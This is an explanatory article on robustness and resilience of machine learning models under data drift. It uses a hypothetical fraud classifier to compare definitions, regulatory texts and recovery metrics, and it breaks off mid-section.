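# Robustness and Resilience in Machine Learning Systems: Avoiding Failure under Drift and Recovering from It

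## Why a deployed model stops working

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from past examples, which future data may not resemble. Robustness and resilience keep a system useful when the data changes. A robust system continues to perform well, while a resilient one may fail, but its operators detect the failure and restore performance quickly.

### Training, deployment and one assumption

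Suppose an online shop wants to stop fraudulent purchases. It gathers a few years of past purchases, each with an input, X (the amount, the hour, the country, the age of the account), and a label, Y (whether the purchase was in fact fraudulent or genuine). In training, an algorithm adjusts the internal numbers of a mathematical function, called a classifier, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Engineers test the classifier on past purchases that they kept out of training and deploy it if it scores well enough. The shop then uses its outputs to block or approve live purchases.

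That score predicts live performance only if the live purchases come from the same probability distribution as the old ones. In *The Silent Problem*, Bennett, Balusu and colleagues (2022) describe this as the assumption that what happened in the past is likely to happen again. The expected error rate of a fixed function depends only on the function and the distribution of the data. The function does not change after deployment, so a lasting rise in errors means that the data have changed. Large models also lose performance on data from after their training, and *Temporal Generalization* (2025) lists GPT-4 and Gemini among them.

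### Three kinds of drift

Drift is the general word for a change over time in the distribution of the data a deployed model receives. That distribution, P(X, Y), gives the probability of every combination of input and label, and it splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

P(X) is how often each kind of purchase occurs, and P(Y|X) is the chance that a purchase of a given description is fraudulent. P(Y) is the overall fraud rate, and P(X|Y) describes what fraudulent or genuine purchases typically look like. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) and *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) name each kind of drift according to which of these terms changes.

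In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, when the shop opens in a new country, orders from new accounts may go from rare to common, though each is as risky as before. The classifier can still do worse, because training fitted it closely only to the kinds of purchase that were common in the past. Its predictions for rare kinds were already poor, and those purchases now make up a larger share of orders.

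In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, when a new fraud ring uses familiar methods, fraud becomes more frequent but looks the same. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports a real case in which the fraud rate fell from 4.32% to 3.13% and then rose to 3.75% over successive periods, while two tests detected no change in P(Y|X).

A movement of that size can matter more than it seems to. Suppose that some pattern, a new card with express delivery, occurs in 50% of frauds and 2% of genuine orders, and that this never changes. By Bayes' rule, at the higher fraud rate the chance that such an order is fraudulent is

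(0.50 × 0.0432) / (0.50 × 0.0432 + 0.02 × 0.9568) ≈ 53%

At the lower fraud rate, the probability that one of these orders is fraudulent is 45%. A shop that blocks orders more likely to be fraudulent than legitimate should therefore block them when the fraud rate is higher and approve them when it is lower. The kinds of drift overlap, because label shift also changes P(Y|X). The change is called label shift when all of it results from a change in the frequency of the labels. A change in the fraud rate does not prove label shift, since an influx of safe customers would also lower the rate.

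In concept drift, the relation P(Y|X) changes, so the same input now calls for a different prediction. For example, fraudsters who used to buy expensive electronics at night switch to small daytime orders from old, hijacked accounts, so a pattern that once indicated a loyal customer now often indicates fraud. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, attribute drift in card payments to changes in both customers' habits and fraudsters' strategies. Their evidence includes a stream of more than 75 million transactions over three years. Holzinger and Colletti note that, in practice, the three kinds of drift rarely occur alone.

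### Shapes of drift

Drift also varies in how it develops over time. Abrupt drift happens from one day to the next, as when stolen card numbers from a large leak go on sale. Gradual drift takes weeks or months, as a new pattern slowly replaces the old one. Sadeghian and colleagues separately list incremental drift, in which the pattern itself changes in small steps. Recurring drift brings back earlier conditions, such as Christmas shopping. The type of drift affects which data are useful. Just after an abrupt drift, old data are misleading and new data are scarce. When drift recurs, data from last December may be a better guide than data from last month.

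Drift can recur even when the data look steady. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) found a yearly cycle in the errors of models that predicted flight delays and hospital waits, although the raw data showed no seasonal pattern. They also trained the same neural network on a full year of weather data and on three months. Training on three months produced a stronger cycle of errors, with higher peaks.

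### Corruption is a fault, not a drift

Some changes in the data are faults. For example, a programming error makes the payment system send amounts in cents instead of euros, so every purchase looks a hundred times larger. Sadeghian and colleagues call this corruption and distinguish it from drift, because an upstream fault alters the features the model receives while the relation it should learn stays the same. The right response is to fix the data feed, not to adapt the model. If the shop retrained its classifier on the faulty amounts, the classifier would fail as soon as somebody repaired the payment system. Unfortunately, corruption and concept drift both raise the error rate, so an operator who monitors only errors cannot tell which has happened.

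The line between a fault and drift is not always clear. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems in one healthcare organisation and found that the decline in their risk estimates was associated much more strongly with missing and late inputs than with changes in patient demographics. If a laboratory value reaches the model late because ward routines have changed, the delay is a fault if the hospital can restore the old timing, but drift if the new routine is permanent and the model has to work with late values.

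### Late labels and silent failure

Ordinary programs often break visibly. For example, a program that expects a number stops with an error message if it receives text. A classifier, however, returns an answer for any input of the right format, and a wrong answer looks just like a right one. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) observes that machine learning systems "tend to fail silently" because nobody can compute their error on new data directly without the labels.

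The true label for a prediction also arrives late, after a period called the label delay. In online fraud detection, the usual label is the chargeback, the bank's return of money to the cardholder. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains that chargebacks lag because the cardholder must first notice the misuse and then dispute it. Investigators supply some labels sooner, but Dal Pozzolo and co-authors observe in a 2015 paper that investigators have time to check only a small number of alerts. The system itself flagged those purchases, so checking them reveals little about the frauds it missed.

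Estimates of how long true labels take to arrive differ even within fraud detection. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the delay at several days for most card transactions. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives 30 to 180 days for fraud, because disputes and investigations take that long to finish, and one to three years for consumer credit. In Kopanitsa's hospital systems, the delay was between a day and eight weeks.

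In the worst case, an operator cannot detect a failure until labels arrive. Solozobov demonstrated this with 1.37 million consumer loans by altering the labels while leaving the inputs unchanged, which is pure concept drift. Four monitors of the inputs and the model's scores registered exactly zero change in every period. This was expected, since a fixed function gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Conversely, Rabanser and colleagues stress that many changes that do appear in the inputs are harmless.

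A team that has labels can still miss a failure if it tracks the wrong metric. For the first six months after deployment, two of Kopanitsa's systems ranked patients by risk almost as well as in validation, but their predicted probabilities no longer matched the true frequencies. That mismatch matters in a hospital that acts whenever the predicted risk crosses a threshold.

### Instacart in the spring of 2020

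The best-known case comes from the pandemic. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, uses a model to estimate the chance that its shoppers will find a given item in a given store. Vanian (2020) interviewed the company's machine learning director, Sharath Rao, for *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, and reported that the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61%, beginning in mid-March. Customers had stripped the shelves of toilet paper, hand sanitizer and eggs almost overnight, and the model had been trained on data from calmer weeks. Much of this was abrupt concept drift, meaning that the chance of finding the same item in the same store had suddenly changed.

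Bennett and colleagues, among others, repeat the fall from 93% to 61% as a fall in the model's accuracy. Vanian's wording is narrower and refers to the accuracy of a metric for how many items shoppers find. Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, an interview with its chief technology officer, similarly reports a drop of nearly 30% in ordered items found. How many items shoppers find depends on the state of the shelves as well as on the model, so the fall measures the whole service in a crisis, not just the model's predictions.

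Label delay did not slow the recovery, because shoppers mark each item as found or not found while they shop. The team shortened the period of past data used for its predictions, from several weeks to at most ten days by Vanian's account, and from 30 days to a week or even three days by Instacart's. By June the metric had climbed only to about 85%. In a later post, Instacart attributes this to models generally needing many new observations to adapt after an abrupt shift. While they adapt, the company adjusts the threshold that decides which items it offers for sale.

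### How commonly models age

Shocks like that of 2020 are rare, but slower decline seems to be common. In 2022 Vela and colleagues published what they described as the first analysis of AI "aging". They chose 32 datasets without abrupt changes, drawn from hospital operations, weather, air travel and finance, and applied four standard types of model to each. They repeatedly trained a model on the year of data before a random date and compared its error some time later with its error at the start. Quality declined in 91% of the 128 pairings of model and dataset. Some models worsened slowly, while others held up for a long time and then broke down. On one dataset a neural network performed well for about a year and then began to deteriorate, whereas a linear model stayed accurate throughout.

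The paired models show only that the same drift can ruin one model and spare another. The paper goes further, concluding that ageing is a phenomenon of its own, which drift can trigger but not fully explain. But a fixed function on an unchanging distribution does not get worse on average, so something in the data must have moved, perhaps too subtly to show in a plot. The 91% figure describes the pairings chosen for the study, and *High Time for Pathology AI* rightly warns against treating it as an estimate of how many tools in a particular field will degrade.

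In measurements from 2026, models performed worse on later data, but the size of the drop varied considerably. Holzinger and Colletti trained image models on American high-school portraits up to a given year and found that accuracy fell by 7 to 14 percentage points on later portraits. Most of their models for sorting scientific abstracts by subject lost only about 3 points on a 100-point scale. Kopanitsa's four systems ran unchanged for 18 to 24 months, and all four declined in AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. The largest drop was from 0.86 to 0.79, and the smallest, from 0.84 to 0.82, could be due to chance.

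Some of a model's apparent decline can come from the metric used to evaluate it. In *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials*, PR-AUC fell from 0.881 in the first month to 0.777 over the first twelve months. PR-AUC depends on how common denials are, and their share fell from about 45% to 33% over the same windows. AUROC, which does not depend on that share, fell by only 0.035.

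### Preventing the drop or shortening it

Some invented figures for the shop make the practical choice easier to see. Its classifier makes 10,000 predictions a day, and the shop counts accuracy below 85% as failure. (Accuracy keeps the arithmetic simple. Where only 4% of purchases are fraudulent, a classifier that approved everything would be 96% accurate, so real fraud teams need other measures.) An abrupt drift comes every 70 days. The shop can choose between two models:

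| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the drift | 92% | 90% |
| Accuracy after the drift | 74% | 86% |
| Wrong decisions a day, before | 800 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions a day, after | 2,600 | 1,400 |
| Days until accuracy is back | 10 | 10 |
| Days in failure | 10 | 0 |

The shop spends seven of the ten days waiting for labels and three retraining and releasing the model. Seven days is at the short end of real label delays. If labels arrived 90 days late, the next drift would occur before the shop had any labels from the last one.

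The shop can reduce its losses in two ways. It can prevent the drop by choosing or building a model like B that drift harms less, or it can keep A and shorten the drop, avoiding 1,800 wrong decisions for each day cut from the ten. Bennett and colleagues call prevention robustness and quick recovery resilience. They want both but would put prevention first, because recovery is only reactive. The table doesn't settle whether prevention should come first, because B makes 200 more wrong decisions than A on every ordinary day.

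## What robustness and resilience mean

Bennett and colleagues call a model robust if it maintains performance during a disruption, as the shop's Model B does, and resilient if it returns to normal performance afterward, as Model A does. They took the distinction from work on climate risk and on recovery from the pandemic and applied it to healthcare models that drift.

A literal reading of "maintain performance" would exclude Model B, which loses four points. Setting a performance floor solves this problem. Let p(t) be the accuracy on day t and f the floor, which is 85% for the shop.

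- A model is robust to a drift that begins on day s if p(t) ≥ f on every day from s onwards, without a repair.
- A system is resilient to a drift if, after p(t) falls below f, the system detects the failure, limits the harm and brings p(t) back to f or higher within a time that the operator set in advance.

The time limit matters because even a shop that takes two years to replace a broken classifier eventually restores its performance. Robustness and resilience are both relative to a particular drift. Model A would be robust to a drift that lowered its performance by only five points.

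Resilience is a property of the whole system, since a fixed function cannot repair itself. The shop's ten-day recovery depends on the people who supply labels, the retraining code and the engineers who release the new version. Without them, Model A would stay at 74%.

The floor also has to apply to performance rather than availability. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) examines European and British rules on operational resilience in finance, which cover AI and other technology. Under the conventional approach, a firm sets the longest outage it can tolerate for a service. If a model's accuracy falls sharply but the service stays up, the firm records no breach. In the shop, Model A still answers all 10,000 requests a day during the ten days of failure, but it makes 18,000 more mistakes than usual in total.

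### From forests to organisations

The idea that critical systems ought to be resilient comes from ecology. Lindseth, in *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research*, follows Benjamin Sims in tracing it to a 1973 article by the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling. Holling defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, so a system that returned faster was more stable. He defined resilience as the ability to absorb change and persist. In one of his examples, the forest of eastern Canada, an insect called the spruce budworm is very rare for long periods, then multiplies and destroys the mature balsam fir. Six such outbreaks had occurred since the early 1700s. The forest is unstable because the numbers of insects and trees swing widely, but it is resilient because each outbreak makes room for young trees and the same species persist.

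Speed of recovery is now often used to measure resilience, but Holling used it to measure stability. What he called resilience is closer to what Bennett and colleagues call robustness. The match is loose, because a forest that has lost its mature fir can still be resilient in Holling's sense even though it has hardly maintained its performance.

*Four concepts for resilience* (Woods, 2015) sorts the word's later uses into four groups. Resilience can mean rebound, the return to equilibrium after a trauma, or it can be a synonym for robustness. It can also mean graceful extensibility, a system's ability to stretch when a surprise pushes it past its limits, or an architecture that preserves the ability to adapt as conditions keep changing. In the shop, the ten-day repair is a rebound. The shop would show graceful extensibility if its fraud investigators responded to a scam nobody had imagined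 by writing a temporary rule and borrowing staff from customer service. It would be resilient in the fourth sense if its budget and software let it keep adapting in this way for years.

In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods prefers the third sense and contrasts it with brittleness, a rapid collapse once events push a system past its boundaries. Woods warns that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise. The quantity to watch is saturation, the share of the capacity to respond that current events have already used up. The shop needs ten days for each repair. With a drift every 70 days, it spends a seventh of its time on repairs. If drifts came every eight days, each new one would arrive before the shop had dealt with the last, and it would never catch up. The recovery time after a single drift doesn't show whether the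 shop can keep up with repeated ones.

### Rival usages

The word "resilience" has spread quickly in engineering, and its meaning varies from field to field. In *Beyond Robustness*, Prorok, Malencia and colleagues (2021) counted 150 papers with "resilience" or "resilient" as a keyword in one large database for the year 2000, and more than 2,200 for 2021.

In safety-critical industries, resilience can mean fault tolerance. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by specialists from aviation, rail and car companies, define resilience as a system's ability to keep operating despite an error or fault. They count operating conditions that differ from those of training as a fault, so drift qualifies. They divide the possible conditions into nested regions. The model works as intended in the innermost region, and it still works in the next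 because it is robust. Farther out, the model fails but other parts of the system prevent a general failure, and they reserve the word resilience for this region. Beyond it, the system fails too. This scheme makes it easy to distinguish the failure of a component from the failure of the service. It does not cover a system that fails for ten days and then recovers, although the white paper lists recovery from an abnormal state among the open problems.

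Roboticists and network engineers often use "resilience" to mean coping with unforeseen events. For Prorok and colleagues, who study teams of robots, robustness means withstanding disturbances of a known kind and limited size without changing the team's structure, while resilience means reorganising or adapting in response to unknown shocks. They argue that robustness alone is not enough, because protection against one disturbance can increase exposure to another. For example, a simple feedback controller that reduces its error at some frequencies increases it at others. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) adds that a network able to withstand the worst conceivable case would need far too much spare equipment.

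This vocabulary suits planning because it separates the drifts a team has prepared for from the rest. It is awkward for judging results, because two shops with the same model and the same drift could reach different verdicts if their designers had anticipated different drifts. The definition can also give conflicting answers. If nobody foresaw the drift that Model B survived, B withstood an unknown shock, as a resilient system should, but did so without reorganising anything.

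The most exact definition comes from research on attackers who alter an input slightly to fool a classifier. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro et al., 2021) builds it in steps. Let g be the classifier, x an input, A(x) the set of altered versions of x that an attacker could produce, and N(x) a set of inputs close to x.

- g is stable on x if it gives every member of A(x) the same label as x.
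- g is robust on x if it is stable on x and its label for x is correct.
- g is resilient on x if it is robust on x and also stable on every input in N(x).

On any test set, the share of inputs on which g is resilient cannot exceed the share on which it is robust, which cannot exceed its accuracy. Including the neighbours in N(x) makes a high score less dependent on a lucky choice of test set. In the paper's illustration, one classifier has a robustness of 0.7 on one test set and 0.4 on another that differs only slightly, while its resilience is 0.4 on both. Engineers can prove lower bounds on such figures before deployment. But the definition does not include time, so it cannot describe recovery, and it assumes that the correct label for each input never changes. After concept drift, a classifier could therefore be as stable as before but misclassify half its inputs.

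Finally, resilience can be an umbrella term. *Resilience* (2026), which deals with social and economic systems, requires the ability both to withstand shocks and to recover from them. Wang, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems*, include four capabilities and distinguish them using two levels of performance, an intended level and a lower minimum. A robust system stays at the intended level without changing its configuration, and an adaptable one stays there by changing it. A survivable system falls below the intended level but not below the minimum, and then returns. A recoverable system comes back from below the minimum. A buyer who wants a service that keeps working can ask for resilience in this broad sense and leave the means to the supplier, but can no longer tell from the word whether to expect failures.

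Properties grouped under an umbrella term need not occur together, though the shared name can suggest that they do. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines groups of software agents that learn by trial and error. Some recovered well from a disturbed starting position but failed under constant noise, while others coped with the noise but could not recover from a disturbed start.

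The two fraud models compare differently under each usage. The last row assumes an intended level of 90% and a minimum of 85%.

| Meaning of resilience | Model A (falls to 74%, repaired after 10 days) | Model B (falls to 86%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery after failure (Bennett and colleagues) | Resilient, not robust | Robust |
| Fault tolerance (Delseny and colleagues) | Not resilient, unless another component kept the service going | Robust |
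| Coping with unforeseen shocks (Prorok and colleagues) | Resilient if nobody foresaw the drift | Robust if the designers foresaw the drift, otherwise unclear |
| Stability under altered inputs (Calzavara and colleagues) | The drift does not decide it | The drift does not decide it |
| Umbrella term (Wang and colleagues) | Resilient (recoverable) | Resilient (survivable) |

The first usage is the most convenient for a shop that has to choose between the two models, because it has a different word for what each one offers.

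### What the official texts require

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's risk management framework, defines the two words separately. It discusses robustness, a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", together with validity and reliability. It discusses resilience together with security and gives it two meanings. Under the first, a system is resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events, or if it keeps its functions through change and degrades gracefully where necessary. Under the second, resilience is the ability to return to normal function after such an event. Model B fits the first meaning, while Model A fits only the second. NIST is now revising the framework.

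*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for AI audits, separates robustness from resilience because auditors need different methods to check that a system performs correctly and to check that it fails safely. It describes resilience as fragmented across existing frameworks and labels its own resilience category "emerging".

The EU's AI Act does not define robustness, but it explains the term partly through resilience. Article 15, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces, requires an "appropriate level" of robustness from high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. It also requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and lists redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as a possible way to achieve robustness. In principle, a lender could therefore meet the robustness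 requirement with a credit model that sometimes fails, provided that a good enough backup takes over.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, criticise a mismatch between the Act and the research meant to support it. Apart from its rules for general-purpose models such as large language models, the Act regulates AI systems, whereas machine learning researchers mostly study models. A model is one component of a system, alongside sensors, databases, user interfaces and the steps that process inputs and outputs. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component and use the results to determine how the whole system performs, so a good robustness score for the model alone would not show compliance.

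They also ask how "appropriate" fits with "as resilient as possible", which seems stricter. They read the second phrase as spelling out the first, within limits that depend on the system's purpose and the state of the art. The Act also requires high-risk systems to perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle, but gives no measure of consistency. They discuss low variance over time as one possible measure. If each fall and recovery in accuracy happens instantly, the standard deviation over the 70 days from one drift to the next is 6.3 percentage points for Model A and 1.4 for Model B. By this measure, B is more consistent than A, but a model whose accuracy stayed at 60% would be more consistent than either.

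These requirements will take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in listed areas such as education and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives these dates. An amending regulation of May 2026 postponed the deadlines, partly because the technical standards were late. By October, the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

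### Reliability, fault tolerance and graceful degradation

Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Engineers usually express it as a probability, which depends on how often drift occurs. If drift occurs every 70 days, Model A has only a 43% chance of getting through a randomly chosen 30-day period without failure. If drift occurred once in ten years, the chance would be about 99%, although Model A would be no more robust. Resilience and reliability do not imply each other either, as Wang and colleagues point out, because a system may always recover from frequent failures or never recover from a rare one.

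Fault tolerance usually concerns failures inside the system. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) distinguishes these internal anomalies from changes in the environment, but describes the relation between the two as unsettled. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, says a fault-tolerant application should keep at least its basic functions when the AI component fails. Classical fault-tolerance methods assume known types of failure, such as a crashed machine or a lost connection, and *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) describes them as necessary but insufficient for machine learning. When fraudsters change their habits, every part of the shop's software still works as built, so checking for broken parts will not reveal the problem.

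Graceful degradation means that performance falls by a limited amount instead of collapsing. A system that degrades gracefully can still fail, as when a model slides from 92% to 84% over a year and ends below the required minimum. In Woods's graceful extensibility, by contrast, the system draws on new resources to keep meeting its goals.

### A test with three questions

Three questions settle most disputes about which word applies:

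1. Is the subject the model or the whole system?
2. Did the subject's performance cross the floor?
3. Did something have to change to restore it?

If performance stayed above the floor, the system was robust to that drift. If performance fell below the floor and recovered because something in the system changed, such as a retrained model or a switch to a backup, the system was resilient. If performance recovered without any change to the system, the drift passed on its own. For example, a classifier that fails every December and works again in January without any change to it is neither robust nor resilient.

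The answers are less obvious for an ensemble, a group of models that decide together. Suppose three classifiers vote on each purchase, each is 92% accurate and their errors are independent. The majority is right 98% of the time. If drift lowers one member's accuracy to 74%, the majority is still right 96% of the time without any intervention, so the member has failed and the ensemble is robust. Delseny and colleagues would call this resilience, because they treat the failed member as a fault that the vote masks. Drift can also affect all the members at once, especially if they learned from the same data. If all three fall to 74%, the majority is right only 83% of the time, which is below the floor even with independent errors. The white paper therefore discusses using members with different training data, model types or inputs, and warns that such differences are hard to ensure.

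A model that updates itself after every example is always changing, so the third question alone is not enough to classify it. The system to classify is the model together with its updating rule. If the updates keep accuracy above 85%, the system is robust, since there was no failure to repair. If accuracy falls to 74% and the updates raise it again, the system is resilient. After an abrupt drift as severe as Model A's, the shop should expect resilience rather than robustness, because the first labels from after the change arrive a week late, however fast the model can learn.

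Other models abstain, meaning they decline to answer when they are too uncertain. Suppose that after the drift Model A answers 6,000 of the day's 10,000 purchases with 88% accuracy and declines the rest. Its accuracy on those answers is above the floor, but the system's accuracy also depends on the other 4,000 purchases. If the shop has enough reviewers and they decide 95% of these correctly, overall accuracy is 90.8% and the system is robust. If the shop instead uses a crude rule that is right 70% of the time, overall accuracy is 80.8% and the system has failed. The floor should therefore cover declined cases too, because otherwise a model could stay above it by answering almost nothing.

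A hot standby is a second model that runs alongside the first and can take over from it. Suppose that Model A drops to 74%, the switch takes an hour and the standby is 88% accurate. Accuracy is below the floor during that hour, but the average for the day is 87%. The system failed and was resilient if accuracy is measured hourly, with a recovery time of one hour, but it was robust if accuracy is measured daily. This helps to explain why Bennett and colleagues can list backup models under resilience while Article 15 lists them under robustness. The shop has to set the measuring period along with the floor. It should also not expect a one-hour switch after a drift, because label delay can hide the drop, and a standby trained on the same data may have dropped too.

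The last case is a model that never fails because its floor is low. If the floor is 70%, Model A counts as robust without any improvement, and if it is 88%, Model B fails too. Calzavara and colleagues note a similar problem with stability, since a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly stable but useless. The three questions don't reveal a badly chosen floor. NIST leaves such thresholds to human judgement, and the shop should set its floor before the drift, so that the results can't influence the choice. One reasonable floor is the accuracy below which the shop would do better to replace the classifier with a simple rule.

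## Measuring the drop and the recovery

Once the shop has a floor, it can say whether a system was robust or resilient to a given drift. To compare two systems, it also needs to know how far performance fell, how long the fall lasted and how many mistakes it caused, all of which can come from one curve.

### The performance curve

The curve plots accuracy against time. Model A's accuracy is steady at 92%, drops to 74% on the day of the drift, stays there for ten days and jumps back to 92% when the retrained model goes live. Researchers have drawn such curves since 2003 to study how power grids, water systems and hospitals get through disasters. *Infrastructure Resilience Curves* (Poulin and Kane, 2021) reviews 273 publications on such curves and classifies the numbers that analysts derive from them. Four of these numbers are enough for the shop. Let p₀ be the usual accuracy before the drift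 and p(t) the accuracy on day t.

- The depth of the drop is p₀ minus the lowest value of p(t).
- The recovery time runs from the first day below the floor until accuracy is back at the floor or higher.
- The level regained is the accuracy at which the curve settles after the repair.
- The area lost is the sum of p₀ − p(t) over the days of the disruption. Its unit is the point-day, one percentage point of accuracy lost for one day.

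Many infrastructure studies instead measure recovery time until performance fully returns to normal. For Model A, this gives the same result as measuring until accuracy reaches the floor, because the repair takes effect all at once. If accuracy rose in a straight line from 74% to 92% over the ten days, it would cross the floor after about six days and reach its old level after ten. The area lost would be a triangle half the size of the original rectangle.

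Time to full recovery is undefined if a system never returns to its original level. By June 2020, for example, Instacart's measure of items found had regained 24 of the 32 points it lost, reaching about 85%. It had barely recovered if the threshold was 85%, but it had not if recovery meant regaining all 32 points.

Real curves are also noisy, and noise can look like recovery. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug et al., 2022) defines restoration time as the time from a known drift to the first moment when performance matches its earlier average. Suppose the shop applied this definition to batches of ten purchases, the batch size in the paper's demonstration. A model stuck at 74% gets all ten right by luck in about 5% of batches, so on average it would count as restored after about 20 batches, or half an hour of purchases. The shop can avoid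 most false recoveries by requiring several good days in a row.

Moving the boundary between degradation and recovery changes the length of each phase but not the total area lost. Analysts who draw the boundaries by hand get different results, so Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, trained classifiers to label each moment of a curve as normal, degraded or recovering. On simulated wireless networks, the classifiers often mislabeled recovery as continuing degradation, but the best estimates of the area lost were still off by less than 1% on average.

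### The two fraud models compared

Availability is the share of time a system spends at or above the floor. With a drift every 70 days, Model A spends 60 days at or above the floor and 10 days below it, so its availability is 60 / (60 + 10), or about 86%. Kwasinski (2018) uses a similar measure as the basic metric of resilience for power grids.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the drop | 18 points | 4 points |
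| Recovery time | 10 days | No failure |
| Level regained | 92% | 90% |
| Area lost | 180 point-days | 40 point-days |
| Extra errors | 18,000 | 4,000 |
| Availability | 86% | 100% |

At 10,000 predictions a day, one percentage point is 100 predictions, so 180 point-days are 18,000 extra errors. Both models make 74,000 errors between one drift and the next, although Model B does better on every row except the level regained. The area lost compares each model only with its own usual accuracy, which is lower for B. Against a common reference of 92%, B loses 2 points on each of 60 ordinary days and 6 points on each of 10 bad days, which also adds up to 180 point-days.

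The conversion from point-days to errors works only while the daily number of purchases stays the same. If the drift came during a Christmas rush of 30,000 purchases a day, Model A's 180 point-days would mean 54,000 extra errors. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), which compares 30 detectors of malicious Windows programs, therefore weights each period's score by the number of files in that period.

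Different failures can have the same area. A drop of 60 points for three days also has an area of 180 point-days. So does a drop of 6 points for 30 days, which would never take a 92% model below the floor. *6G Resilience* (2025), a white paper on future mobile networks, shows two different recovery paths with the same area-based score. If every wrong decision does the shop about the same harm, the area is the right measure and the shape doesn't matter. If a sudden wave of errors would overwhelm the staff who handle complaints, the shop also needs to know the depth of the drop. The area also leaves out the effort of the repair, which *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) measures separately for AI agents.

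Availability does not depend on depth at all. A model that fell to 20% for ten days would have the same 86% as Model A, and so would a model that failed for one day every week. The choice of floor, on the other hand, can decide a model's availability, just as it decides whether the model counts as robust:

| Floor | Availability of Model A | Availability of Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 100% |
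| 85% | 86% | 100% |
| 88% | 86% | 86% |
| 91% | 86% | 0% |

Raising the floor from 85% to 91% takes Model B from always available to never available, although its predictions are the same.

### Averages and short disasters

An average over a long period can make a serious failure look minor. Model A's accuracy averages 80% of its usual level over the ten days of failure, 97% over the 70 days between drifts, and would average 99.5% over a year with a single drift. If a model's accuracy fell to 20% for one day and was 92% for the other 29 days of the month, its monthly average would be 89.6%, well above the floor.

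Testing too rarely can also miss a short failure. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, trained a neural network on 20 image-recognition tasks in sequence while replaying saved examples from earlier tasks. Its average accuracy at the end was 32.9%. Tests after every training step showed that accuracy on old tasks collapsed whenever a new task began, then partly recovered. A worst-case score, which uses the lowest accuracy on each old task, was 4.1% with these tests but 7.1% with tests every 1,000 steps, which missed the lowest points. A shop that continuously updates its live model could go through a similar collapse between two daily reports.

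Studies of malware detectors often summarise the whole curve as the Area Under Time (AUT). *DRMD* (2025) gives the formula, where P(k) is the performance in period k and N is the number of periods:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [P(k) + P(k + 1)] / 2, with k running from 1 to N − 1

This is the average height of the curve, so a detector that falls steadily from 90% to 70% gets the same score as one that stays at 80%. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) also measure the slope. On their main benchmark, which covers 30 months of Android apps, performance declined for every method they tested, even though they updated the classifiers monthly. It did not decline on two of their three other datasets.

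The score also depends on the training period, an effect that *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) calls "temporal luck". Across several training periods, two Android malware detectors had average AUTs of 0.72 and 0.70, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.10. A test with a single training period could easily have reversed their ranking.

### A stale model or harder data

Accuracy can fall because the model is out of date, in which case retraining helps. It can also fall because the task has become harder, so that no available model does as well as before. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate these causes by comparing the old model with a freshly trained one. Let A(t, τ) be the accuracy of a model trained on data from time t and tested on data from time τ. The temporal transfer ratio is

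g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

The denominator is the accuracy of the same method when trained on data from the test period. If the model trained on older data is more accurate, the ratio is set to 1.

Suppose the shop's accuracy falls from 92% to 74%. If a fresh model is 92% accurate on the new purchases, g is 0.80 and retraining would recover all 18 points. If a fresh model reaches only 76%, g is 0.97 and retraining would gain 2 points. The shop would then do better to look for new inputs or send more purchases to human reviewers. The shop still needs the floor as well as g, because a model can match a fresh one and still be too inaccurate to use.

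An earlier method, by Shaker and Hüllermeier, uses reference models to time the recovery. *Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift* (2021) describes the timing as starting when performance falls below 95% of the level achieved on purely old data and ending when it rises above 95% of the level achieved on purely new data. If the new data is harder, a system can therefore count as recovered without regaining its old accuracy.

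Iovine and colleagues add three summary measures:

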